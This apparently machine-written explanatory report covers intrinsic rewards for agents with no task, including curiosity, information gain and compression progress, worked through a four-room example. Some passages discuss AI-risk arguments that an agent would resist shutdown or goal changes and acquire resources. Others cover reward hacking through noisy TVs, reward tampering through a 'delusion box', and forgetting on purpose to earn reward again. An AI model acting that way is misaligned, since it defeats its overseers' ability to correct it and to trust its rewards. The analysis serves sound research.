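# Curiosity, learning progress and empowerment as default drives for open-ended agents

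## Drives that need no task: the basic ideas and a worked example

Intrinsic motivation is the tendency of a person, an animal or a machine to explore, learn or practise without any outside reward. Psychologists studied it first. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites Harry Harlow's 1950 observation that monkeys will work at complex puzzles with no outside incentive. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the idea because a machine that acts for a long time in varied surroundings will sometimes have no assigned task. Several of them proposed formulas for a quantity that the agent can try to increase wherever it is, calculated from what it is learning or from what it could do next. The formulas favour different behaviour. It is an open question whether any of them would lead a capable agent to seek power, and whether an agent that could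 choose its own goals would choose one of them.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent, in this field, is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns past actions and observations into the next action, or into a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where most of this work sits, the agent also receives a number called a reward at every step. Write R(s, a) for the reward that follows action a in situation s. The best policy π is then the one with the largest expected return:

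J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

The formula leaves open where R comes from. An extrinsic reward measures success at a task that somebody outside the agent has set. For a simulated walking robot, as Yu and colleagues describe, designers typically combine a reward for survival, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for the effort of control. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own model, learning or options, and refers to no task. Engineers often use the two together, as a weighted sum:

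r = λ r_int + (1 − λ) r_ext

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and curiosity is an aid that keeps the agent exploring until it happens to find something the designers wanted. The question of default drives concerns agents with λ = 1, where the extrinsic term drops out and only the intrinsic reward remains.

A reward can be computed inside the machine without being intrinsic in this sense. For example, a robot that reads its own battery gauge and gets a reward for a full charge is pursuing a target that its designers fixed in advance.

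Most intrinsic rewards require a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe next, because without predictions there are no errors or improvements to measure. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions there before taking them. They compare 24 intrinsic objectives, which they sort into three families. Curiosity objectives reward the model's errors, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy objectives reward visiting situations the agent has rarely been in. Competency objectives reward the ability to bring about reliably different outcomes.

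Keller and colleagues had agents explore under an intrinsic reward alone, so task rewards had no influence on where the agents went or what their world models learned. They then tested whether the models helped with tasks. Across 25 simulated movement tasks, where agents received readings from the body's own joints, many of the intrinsic objectives led to performance as good as that of agents trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a survival game of gathering and crafting played from images, the best objective reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task. A drive without a task can therefore produce competence that is useful to people who set tasks later, but these results don't show whether the agent had anything worth pursuing in the meantime.

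### What makes a drive a default

People who say that an agent would be curious "by default" may mean that its designers built curiosity into it, that it would adopt curiosity if free to choose, or that curiosity would serve whatever other goals it had. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argue for building a drive into a robot. A robot that learns throughout its life should eventually be able to do thousands of tasks. Its engineers cannot write a reward and a graded series of easier practice versions for each one, and they would often misjudge which versions are easier for the robot to learn. The researchers instead gave their robot a single reward that refers to no task, based on how much its prediction errors fell, and observed what it did. On a baby's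 play mat, the robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn and then moved gradually to harder things. An experiment of this sort can settle whether an installed drive works.

No such experiment shows that an agent would adopt the drive if it had the choice. If designers reward a robot for learning and it then seeks out learning, that shows that the reward worked. Whether an agent would adopt the drive depends on what reasons it would have, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives some grounds for doubt. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent values for its own sake. He warns against expecting a machine to have values such as scientific curiosity merely because it is very intelligent. He also argues that an agent with a final goal has reason to keep it, since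 the agent is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it later. He allows exceptions. An agent might want to become the kind of agent that has certain values, or it might adopt honouring its commitments as a new final goal so that others will deal with it. An agent that has no final goal yet has none to protect, so the argument for keeping one's goals can't be used to predict what it would pick.

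The remaining sense of the word comes from the literature on AI risk. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls certain tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", whatever the system's goal. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that values nothing except winning at chess. If somebody turns it off, it wins no more games, so it has reason to resist. If somebody rewrites its goal, it will stop trying to win, so it has reason to guard the goal. With more energy, matter and time it could win more games, so it has reason to acquire them, and nothing in its goal tells it to care who loses out. Bostrom generalised the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis: some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival,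 the preservation of final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources; whether power in general belongs with them is something that philosophers dispute, as Tarsney (2025) reports in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" here because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

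An agent that wants knowledge only as a means behaves differently from one with an installed reward for learning. Bostrom notes that in the standard formal models of decision-making, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions. The first agent would therefore ignore a useless fact, while the second would pursue it anyway. If the first agent had reliable expert advice, it might not bother to learn much at all. We also can't predict anything about an agent with no final goal from instrumental convergence alone. An installed or adopted drive would give the agent a final goal, and the usual reasoning about survival and resources could then apply. For example, an agent that values learning for its own sake has a reason to stay switched on so that it can keep learning.

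### Four quantities measured in bits

Proposals for such a drive borrow most of their vocabulary from information theory, which Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for sending messages over imperfect lines. Four quantities are enough to follow these proposals. All logarithms below are base 2, so the unit is the bit.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome. If the outcome X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

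H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy does not depend on whether the uncertainty can be resolved. A coin that nobody will ever learn to predict and a hidden yes-or-no fact that one look would settle can both have an entropy of 1 bit. This causes much of the trouble with early versions of artificial curiosity.

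Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells you, on average, about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness misreports the result one time in ten. The report carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the coin. The measure is symmetric, so the coin also carries 0.53 bits about the report.

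The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short) measures how far one set of probabilities, p, lies from another, q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

A listener who thought heads and tails equally likely, and who now gives heads a probability of 90% because the witness said "heads", has moved by 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits. The order of p and q matters, since swapping them gives 0.74 bits. The 0.53 bits matches the mutual information calculated earlier because mutual information equals the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, averaged over all possible observations. Kiefer (2025) sets out this identity in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. An agent can therefore calculate how much it expects to learn from an observation and, afterwards, how much it did learn, in the same unit.

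Channel capacity is the largest amount of mutual information that a given connection allows. A channel, in this sense, is any set-up in which an input X affects an output Y, perhaps unreliably, according to fixed probabilities p(y | x). Its capacity is

C = max I(X; Y), taken over all ways p(x) of choosing the input

A switch that should turn a lamp on or off but leaves it in the wrong state one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits. An operator reaches that figure by using both positions equally often. An operator who chooses "on" nine times out of ten gets only 0.21 bits through the same switch. Capacity therefore measures what someone could do with the switch, regardless of what the operator actually does.

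### The five proposals

Three of the drives concern what an agent learns. Information gain, as Dennis Lindley defined it in 1956, measures, in bits, how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress (2008) is the number of bits saved when the agent re-encodes the same history with an improved model. Learning progress, as Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner used it in 2007, is the rate at which the agent's errors fall.

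The other two concern what an agent could do or become, even if it never learns anything more. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can send into its own future observations. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013 that intelligent behaviour comes from raising causal path entropy, the entropy of the paths that a system could follow from its present state over a fixed time.

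### Four rooms

The five drives sound similar when described in words, but a small, fully specified environment lets us calculate where they differ. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses this method with an invented machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent chooses between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and playing with a lively display. The paper calculates the best policy for each reward exactly, without training any agents, so a poor result can't be due to a weak learning algorithm. For specified versions of several well-known rewards, the best policy gathers less evidence about the machine than another available policy would.

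From here on, this report uses an even simpler, invented example. An agent enters one of four rooms and stays there for 12 steps. Each room has a screen and four buttons. At each step, the agent presses one button and then sees what the screen shows.

| Room | What the screen shows | What the buttons do | A possible run of 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Always 0 | Nothing | 000000000000 |
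| Static | A new flip of a fair coin at each step, 0 or 1 | Nothing | 011010001110 |
| Code | A cycle of three bits, over and over | Nothing | 101101101101 |
| Control | One of four states: A, B, C or D | Each button produces its own state | ACCBDAABCDDA |

The agent knows how all the rooms work, except that it does not know which cycle the code room repeats. There are eight possible cycles, from 000 to 111, and before the first step the agent considers them equally likely. It knows that the coin in the static room is fair and that each flip is independent of the last. It also knows which button produces which state in the control room, where the state depends only on the latest press.

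The rooms have no extrinsic rewards or penalties. Nothing in them breaks or runs out, no other agents are present, and nobody can switch the agent off. These are large simplifications, and questions about power will need a richer setting, but they help tell the drives apart because the rooms separate features that ordinary surroundings mix together. A toddler at a toy piano, for example, hears sounds she can't yet predict, in a pattern she could learn, from keys she controls, and an observer would struggle to tell which of these keeps her there. The static room has only the unpredictability, the code room has a pattern the agent can learn but not control, and the control room gives the agent control but leaves it nothing to learn.

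The string on the screen is not enough to identify the room that produced it. If the unknown cycle is 000, the code room shows the same string as the blank room, and the static room will produce 101101101101 about once in 4,096 visits. Any learning-based score for a room therefore has to account for what the agent believed when it entered.

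## Curiosity as surprise and as information gain

### Rewarding prediction error

The oldest formula for artificial curiosity rewards an agent for predicting badly. The agent's world model gives a probability to everything the agent might see next, and the reward is high when the agent sees something to which the model gave a low probability:

r = − log₂ p(observation | history, action)

Information theorists call this quantity surprisal. An observation that the model predicted with certainty gives the agent a reward of 0 bits, one with a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 gives about 10. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, so that an agent would go where its model was poor and collect the observations it needed to improve the model.

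The agent earns nothing in the blank room. It also earns nothing in the control room, because the model can predict the state once it knows which button the agent pressed. In the code room, each of the first three symbols is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent earns 3 bits, and from the fourth step on it can predict everything. In the static room it earns 1 bit at every step for as long as it stays, or 12 bits over 12 steps. An agent that maximises this reward will choose the static room, although there is nothing to learn there.

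A better world model would not change this choice. Suppose that observations really occur with probabilities p, while the agent's model gives them probabilities q. The average reward per step is then

E[− log₂ q] = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The divergence D(p ‖ q) measures how wrong the model is, and it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. The entropy H(p) measures the randomness of the world, which doesn't change as the model improves. Once the agent has learned what it can, all its remaining reward comes from that randomness.

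The reward can still work well where there is little randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received no reward for the game's score and no signal that a game had ended, but one version still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random ones. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity tends to lead to higher scores because game designers arrange new things for players to find as they advance.

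### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers had long illustrated the trouble with randomness with a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing noise and never leaves it. Burda and colleagues built a version of this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room farthest from a goal worth a reward of 1. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a reward for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

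The remote control defeats an earlier remedy. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues proposed that an agent predict only the features of its surroundings that its actions can affect, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts. This screens out a television that changes by itself, but not one that the agent can switch. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the result as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was for. Designers use prediction error to estimate how much an agent will benefit from seeing something, but an agent watching the television gets a high estimate forever without benefiting.

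Most later methods are designed to remove the part of the prediction error that comes from randomness. *How to Stay Curious* does this by estimating how unpredictable each outcome is. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) gives the agent's model an extra input that represents the unpredictable part of the outcome, so that the remaining error reflects only what the agent could still learn. Random network distillation, another common method, trains one neural network to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random but fixed. The error falls as the agent revisits a place, because the second network always gives the same output for the same input.

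*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several of these rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, every cell kept its own fixed picture. In the other half, cells showed a new random picture on every visit. The agents explored for 35,000 steps, and the researchers measured how well the agents' world models had learned the fixed pictures. A model that guesses grey for every pixel has an error of 7.07.

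| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on the fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the pictures | 6.84 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the error expected to remain | 1.86 |

The agents rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing about the fixed pictures and did much worse than agents that wandered at random. Random network distillation failed in the same way when given the pictures as input, because every random picture was new. Bhaskara and Wang's own method did best. They trained an additional network to predict how much error would remain for each cell after learning, and subtracted this from the current error. They have not yet tried the method in a large environment, so it's unclear how well it would work where the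 noise is harder to recognise.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, found a similar failure when they used a reward to choose what a model trained on. The model could train on 24 families of grid puzzles and 8 families of pure noise. With a prediction-error reward, it spent half of its training on noise, compared with a quarter when it sampled all the families equally. It also ended up less accurate on the puzzles than with equal sampling.

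### Information gain

Bhaskara and Wang's subtraction approximates something that probability theory can define exactly. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about how the world works. The agent gives it a probability p(θ) before an observation o and a probability p(θ | o) afterwards. The information gain from o is the divergence between these beliefs:

IG(o) = D( p(θ | o) ‖ p(θ) )

Averaged over the observations the agent might make, this is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the observation, which is a difference of two entropies:

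E[IG] = I(Θ; O) = H(O) − H(O | Θ)

H(O) is the surprisal that the agent expects, or in other words the prediction-error reward. H(O | Θ) is the surprisal that would remain if somebody told the agent which hypothesis was true. For a stay of 12 steps, the rooms score as follows, in bits:

| Room | Expected surprisal | Surprisal if the agent knew the rule | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
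| Static | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Code | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The static room now gives the agent no reward, because it already knows that the coin is fair and can learn nothing more from the flips. An agent that maximises information gain goes to the code room, learns its 3 bits in the first three steps and gets no reward afterwards.

These gains add up over time, which makes them usable as a step-by-step reward. For two observations, the ratio of the agent's final belief to its initial belief splits into two factors, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

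log [ p(θ | o₁, o₂) / p(θ) ] = log [ p(θ | o₁) / p(θ) ] + log [ p(θ | o₁, o₂) / p(θ | o₁) ]

Now average both sides over all the hypotheses and observations that the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The left side becomes the information that both observations together carry about the hypothesis. The right side becomes the information in the first plus the information that the second adds. Repeating the step for n observations gives the chain rule:

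I(Θ; O₁, …, Oₙ) = Σ I(Θ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

An agent therefore can't expect to earn more by taking in the same evidence in smaller pieces. Its expected total also can't exceed H(Θ), its initial uncertainty about the hypotheses, which is 3 bits in the code room. The drive runs out in any world that the agent can learn completely, so designers who want an agent to stay active indefinitely would have to supply it with new things to learn.

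The sum holds only on average. The unreliable witness's report of "heads" moves an agent's belief from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.53 bits. If a second, equally reliable witness then says "tails", the belief moves back to 50%, a gain of 0.74 bits. The agent has gained 1.27 bits in total but believes what it believed at the start. Such cases are balanced by those in which the second witness agrees with the first, where the agent gains only about 0.1 bits. On average, the second report adds 0.21 bits.

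### From experiments to exploring agents

In 1956, Lindley used expected information gain to compare experiments, so that a statistician could choose the most informative one before running any. In 1995, Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made it a reward for a learning agent. Their agent estimated how likely each action was to lead to each outcome, and it received a larger reward when an observation changed those estimates more. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi later introduced the term Bayesian surprise for the divergence between beliefs before and after an observation, and they used this measure to predict where people would look while watching videos.

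An agent that only compares the gains available at its next step can miss most of what there is to learn. If it had to walk down an empty corridor to reach the code room, it would have no reason to set out, because each step along the corridor would teach it nothing. In "Planning to be surprised" (2011), Yi Sun, Faustino Gomez and Schmidhuber worked out how an agent should plan for the sum of its future gains instead.

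Information gain cannot be calculated exactly for a large neural network, because that would require tracking a probability for every possible setting of its weights. VIME, published by Rein Houthooft and colleagues in 2016, keeps a simplified probability distribution over the weights and rewards the agent according to how far each observation shifts that distribution. The accuracy of the reward therefore depends on how well the simplified distribution approximates the exact one.

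Information gain also appears in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions to minimise expected free energy. Kiefer shows that this quantity combines the agent's preferences about what it will observe with the information it expects to gain about hidden states of the world. Without the preferences, only the information gain remains.

An agent can keep gaining information about a hidden state if that state changes after the agent has learned it. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated a small grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could find out whether a source had food only by standing on it. Agents built on active inference mostly stayed around one source, where they could eat and keep checking for food. These agents also preferred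 not to run out of energy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information gain. It shows that an agent can keep gaining information about the present state of one place without exploring much else.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Some theorists have studied agents with unlimited computing power and no goal except knowledge. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, kept most of this design but removed the external reward. His agent needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible.

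The agent's utility depends on how many hypotheses it has ruled out. The hypotheses start with a total weight of 1, and each observation eliminates those that predicted something else. The agent tries to minimize ρ(h), the weight remaining after a history h. In the code room, this weight falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and finally 1/8, when only the true cycle is left.

This agent considers only deterministic worlds, where the same actions always produce the same observations. In the static room, it has no hypothesis that the screen is random, so it can only suppose that the screen is showing one of the 4,096 possible fixed strings of 12 symbols. Every flip rules out half of the remaining strings, so the agent keeps eliminating hypotheses and would stay there. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau acknowledged that the agent might stare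 at a detuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by allowing hypotheses that include randomness and by rewarding expected information gain. They show that the new agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into traps it cannot escape. Later writers call the 2011 design an entropy-seeking agent and the 2013 design an information-seeking agent. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two have the same value function when every world under consideration is deterministic.

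An agent that seeks knowledge also differs from one that seeks to predict well. The easiest way to predict everything is to go somewhere dull, such as the blank room. Orseau points out in the interview that an agent trying to predict all its possible futures might enter a trap on purpose, because its observations would be the same whatever it did. A knowledge-seeking agent gives such a trap no value.

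### The delusion box

Orseau also claimed that an agent can't fake new knowledge the way it can fake an ordinary reward. It can tamper with whatever delivers the reward, but it would learn nothing from observations it fabricated, because it would already know what they contained.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined this claim with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything the agent observes of the world passes through the box, which at first changes nothing. But at every step, the agent can give the box a program that replaces the real observation with any other. Ring and Orseau then asked which kinds of ideal agent would use the box.

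An agent that maximises an external reward would use it, because the reward arrives as part of the observation. The agent can program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would get a perfect reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore start using the box at the latest when

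P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With an expected reward of 0.5, for example, this happens once the agent is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would also use the box. It can have the box display the observations that count as success, which will usually be quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that is rewarded for correct predictions would have the box display something simple, because it would make mistakes predicting the real world.

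The knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box. If it programs the box to show a row of zeros, it already knows what it will see, so seeing the zeros rules out no hypotheses. In terms of the four rooms, the box can only turn the code room into a blank room. By using the box, the agent can learn at most that the box exists. To rule out anything more, it has to let real observations through, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently.

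They present these conclusions as informal arguments, and the argument about knowledge strictly concerns an agent that already knows its true environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Their agents also have unlimited computing power. This matters because an agent with limited computing power could program the box to show the results of a long calculation it hadn't carried out, and so wouldn't know in advance what it would see. The 2011 agent has a further weakness, which is that a source of noise can act as a delusion box for it. Orseau says in the interview that its fascination with static could well be called a form of self-delusion.

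The box alters only what the agent observes, but an agent might instead alter what it remembers. If it could erase the cycle it had learned in the code room, it could learn the cycle again and earn another 3 bits. Mittal and Gupta point out that an agent can gain reward by forgetting and relearning whenever the reward counts improvements but doesn't subtract losses. Information gain is such a reward, because a divergence between beliefs is never negative. The chain rule doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent keeps all its earlier observations.

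Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can rewrite an agent's program. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival, because it can give itself maximum reward as long as its program stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to protect its program so that it can keep choosing informative actions, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

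### Trivial facts

Information gain treats all bits alike. An agent gains 1,000 bits by inspecting 1,000 grains of sand if each is equally likely to be light or dark, independently of the others. It would gain only 3 bits by learning which of eight equally likely laws of physics is true.

The formula gives no extra weight to a law that lets the agent infer many other things. Suppose the agent knows that a law makes all the grains on a second beach the same colour, but doesn't know which colour. It gains 1 bit from the first grain and nothing from the other 999. An agent with time to inspect every grain would prefer the beach without a law, because more remains unknown there. Curious scientists tend to have the opposite preference, since they value facts that explain many others.

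In the standard models of decision-making that Bostrom mentions, information has value only through its effect on decisions, so trivial facts would be discounted. *BAMDP Shaping* judges curiosity rewards by how well they estimate this value. Knowing the number of sand grains has no such value to a navigator, while knowing the laws of physics might have a great deal. But this value can be calculated only for an agent with a task, because one decision is better than another only in relation to some goal. A designer who makes information gain the default drive of an agent with no task must therefore either accept that it may spend its time counting grains or specify in advance which questions matter.

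A related problem remains even after we exclude noise. *BAMDP Shaping* notes that a reward can be immune to a television that flips randomly among a few preset images, yet still trap an agent forever in front of one that shows an endless series of new images. If each new image is a fact that the agent doesn't yet know, the agent does learn by watching, though perhaps not anything that people would want it to learn.

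### Dependence on the agent's hypotheses

Whether something counts as noise depends on what the agent thinks might be true. In the static room, the agent was certain that the screen showed new coin flips. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 10% chance that the screen is playing an old recording of coin flips, and that it counts the recording's content as something it could learn. The agent can't tell from the screen which is true, but its expected information gain is 10% of 12 bits, or 1.2 bits, because it might be learning what is on the recording. If it were certain that there was a recording, it would expect to gain 12 bits and would prefer the static room to the code room. The screen, the buttons and the probabilities of what the agent will see are the same in every case.

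An agent can also lack the hypothesis it needs. Suppose it enters the code room with only one hypothesis, that the screen shows fair coin flips. No observation can change its beliefs, so its information gain is zero. It would leave, although it could have understood the room if its hypotheses had included a repeating cycle. An agent with the same model but rewarded for prediction error would give every symbol a probability of 1/2, receive 1 bit of reward at every step and stay without ever learning the simple pattern. Burda and colleagues warn that a model too limited for its surroundings can trap an agent just as real randomness can.

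Theorists of knowledge-seeking agents avoid missing hypotheses by including an enormous number of them. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent eventually behave optimally in every deterministic world that a computer program could produce. No real agent can consider all of those programs, so its designers choose a model that can represent only some patterns, and that choice also determines much of what the agent will be curious about.

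## Compression progress: reward for a better model of the same data

An agent that enters the code room expecting coin flips gains no information there, because a repeating cycle is not among its hypotheses. A person might eventually look back over the string and notice that it repeats. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress, an agent gets a reward for this kind of discovery, which is finding a better model of data it already has, even if nobody listed that model in advance.

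### The theory in four steps

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber describes an agent that stores its entire history of actions and observations. He thinks this is realistic, and estimates that half of a human brain's storage could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about the data rate of a film. A learning program searches the history for regularities that let it record the same data in fewer bits. Each time it succeeds, the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A separate controller uses reinforcement learning to find actions that will lead to further savings.

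Recording data briefly and predicting them well are closely related. The number of bits needed to record an observation is about equal to its surprisal, so good predictions make for short records. Write L(m, h) for the number of bits needed to record a history h with a model m. The reward for replacing an old model with a new one is then

r = L(m_old, h) − L(m_new, h)

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, recommends including the model's length in L. Otherwise a model could predict the whole history just by storing it, and so appear to have explained it.

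The comparison must also use the same history for both models. Suppose an agent spends 12 steps in the static room and then 12 in the blank room. Its prediction error falls from 1 bit per step to 0 only because it changed rooms. Its model of the 24 symbols is no better than before, so r = 0.

A controller can learn to expect compression progress in places the agent has never visited. Schmidhuber imagines a world where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. The agent can learn to open red boxes even though it can't predict what the next one contains.

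Testing every new model on a lifetime of data would take too long, so Schmidhuber and his colleagues built agents that used shortcuts. Experiments with these agents therefore test approximations of the theory. In one version from 1991, a network learned to predict how much the agent's world model would change at each step. Changes caused by noise cancel out over time, so the network learned to expect little change from noise. In a version developed between 1997 and 2002, two programs bet against each other on the outcomes of experiments, and the winner took the loser's stake.

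### Scoring the code room

Suppose the agent in the code room takes the screen for a series of coin flips. After 12 steps it has recorded 101101101101 at 1 bit per symbol, or 12 bits in all. Then it notices the cycle. It can now replace the record with a rule, "repeat these three symbols", followed by the symbols 101. The symbols take 3 bits. Let ℓ be the number of bits needed to write down the rule, which depends on the language the agent uses for its models. The reward is

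r = 12 − (3 + ℓ) = 9 − ℓ

If the rule takes 5 bits, the agent's reward is 4 bits. If the rule takes more than 9, it uses more bits than it saves, and the agent should keep treating the string as random until it has seen more of it. Discovering the same rule after 300 steps would save 297 − ℓ bits, where ℓ is the rule's length in bits.

The saving also measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose the agent initially gives a rule of length ℓ odds of 1 to 2^ℓ relative to coin flips, so that longer rules start less likely. After 12 symbols, the odds in favour of the cycle are 2^(9 − ℓ) to 1. A saving of 4 bits therefore means the agent should now think the cycle 16 times as likely as coin flips.

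Over a lifetime, these rewards add up to a simple total for an agent that starts with an empty model and predicts each observation from earlier ones. Every new observation lengthens the record by its surprisal, and every improvement of the model shortens it. Whatever was added but is no longer there at the end must have been saved along the way:

total reward = bits that the observations cost on arrival − bits that the whole record takes at the end

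The first term is the reward for prediction error, and the second subtracts whatever the agent never learned to explain. Noise takes as many bits to encode at the end as it did when it arrived, so the agent gets no reward in the static room.

Awkwardly, the formula gives an agent more reward the later it notices the cycle. An agent that notices after 12 steps earns 9 − ℓ bits and then nothing, because it can predict all the later symbols, while one that notices only after 300 steps earns 297 − ℓ bits. Schmidhuber lets the controller influence when learning happens, so it could earn more by letting unexplained data pile up before working on them. Discounting later rewards would weaken this incentive, but he advises avoiding it where possible.

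### How it differs from information gain

The two rewards can rank the same situations in opposite ways. In this table, all figures are in bits for a stay of 12 steps:

| Room and what the agent expects | Cost on arrival | Cost at the end | Compression progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, expecting zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static, expecting coin flips | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, expecting one of eight cycles | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
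| Code, expecting coin flips | 12 | 3 + ℓ | 9 − ℓ | 0 |
| Control, knowing the buttons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that already knows about cycles gains information by finding out which one it faces, without needing a new kind of model. If an agent has never considered cycles, it can't gain information about them, but it can shorten its record by inventing the idea. If this second agent had also expected coin flips in the blank room, it would probably have received even more reward there on its first visit, because "always 0" is a very short rule.

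The difference depends partly on whether the length of the model is counted. Schmidhuber points out that the information-gain reward he used with Storck and Hochreiter in 1995 can also be read as a number of bits saved. An agent that learns which of the eight cycles is true saves 3 bits on its record of the screen, and this saving disappears only if the bits needed to store the cycle in its model are also counted.

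Other researchers treat information gain as the ideal. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) evaluates how well simpler rewards approximate it. One of these compares how well the model predicts the latest observation o before and after learning from it:

r = log p_new(o) − log p_old(o)

This reward is zero for noise as long as the model can't memorise individual observations. A model that memorised each coin flip would raise the probability it assigns to the outcome from 1/2 to 1, which gives a reward of 1 bit per flip. Subtracting any increase in the model's length from the reward prevents this, because storing each flip also takes 1 bit.

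Compression progress also deals better with trivial facts. Inspecting the 1,000 randomly coloured grains of sand earns the agent nothing, because it can't shorten its record of them. Discovering the law that makes all the grains on the second beach the same colour reduces its record of those grains from 1,000 bits to 1 bit plus the length of the law. The agent therefore earns more for finding facts that explain many others, which scientists also value. But it earns the same reward for a law of physics as for a wallpaper pattern if both save the same number of bits.

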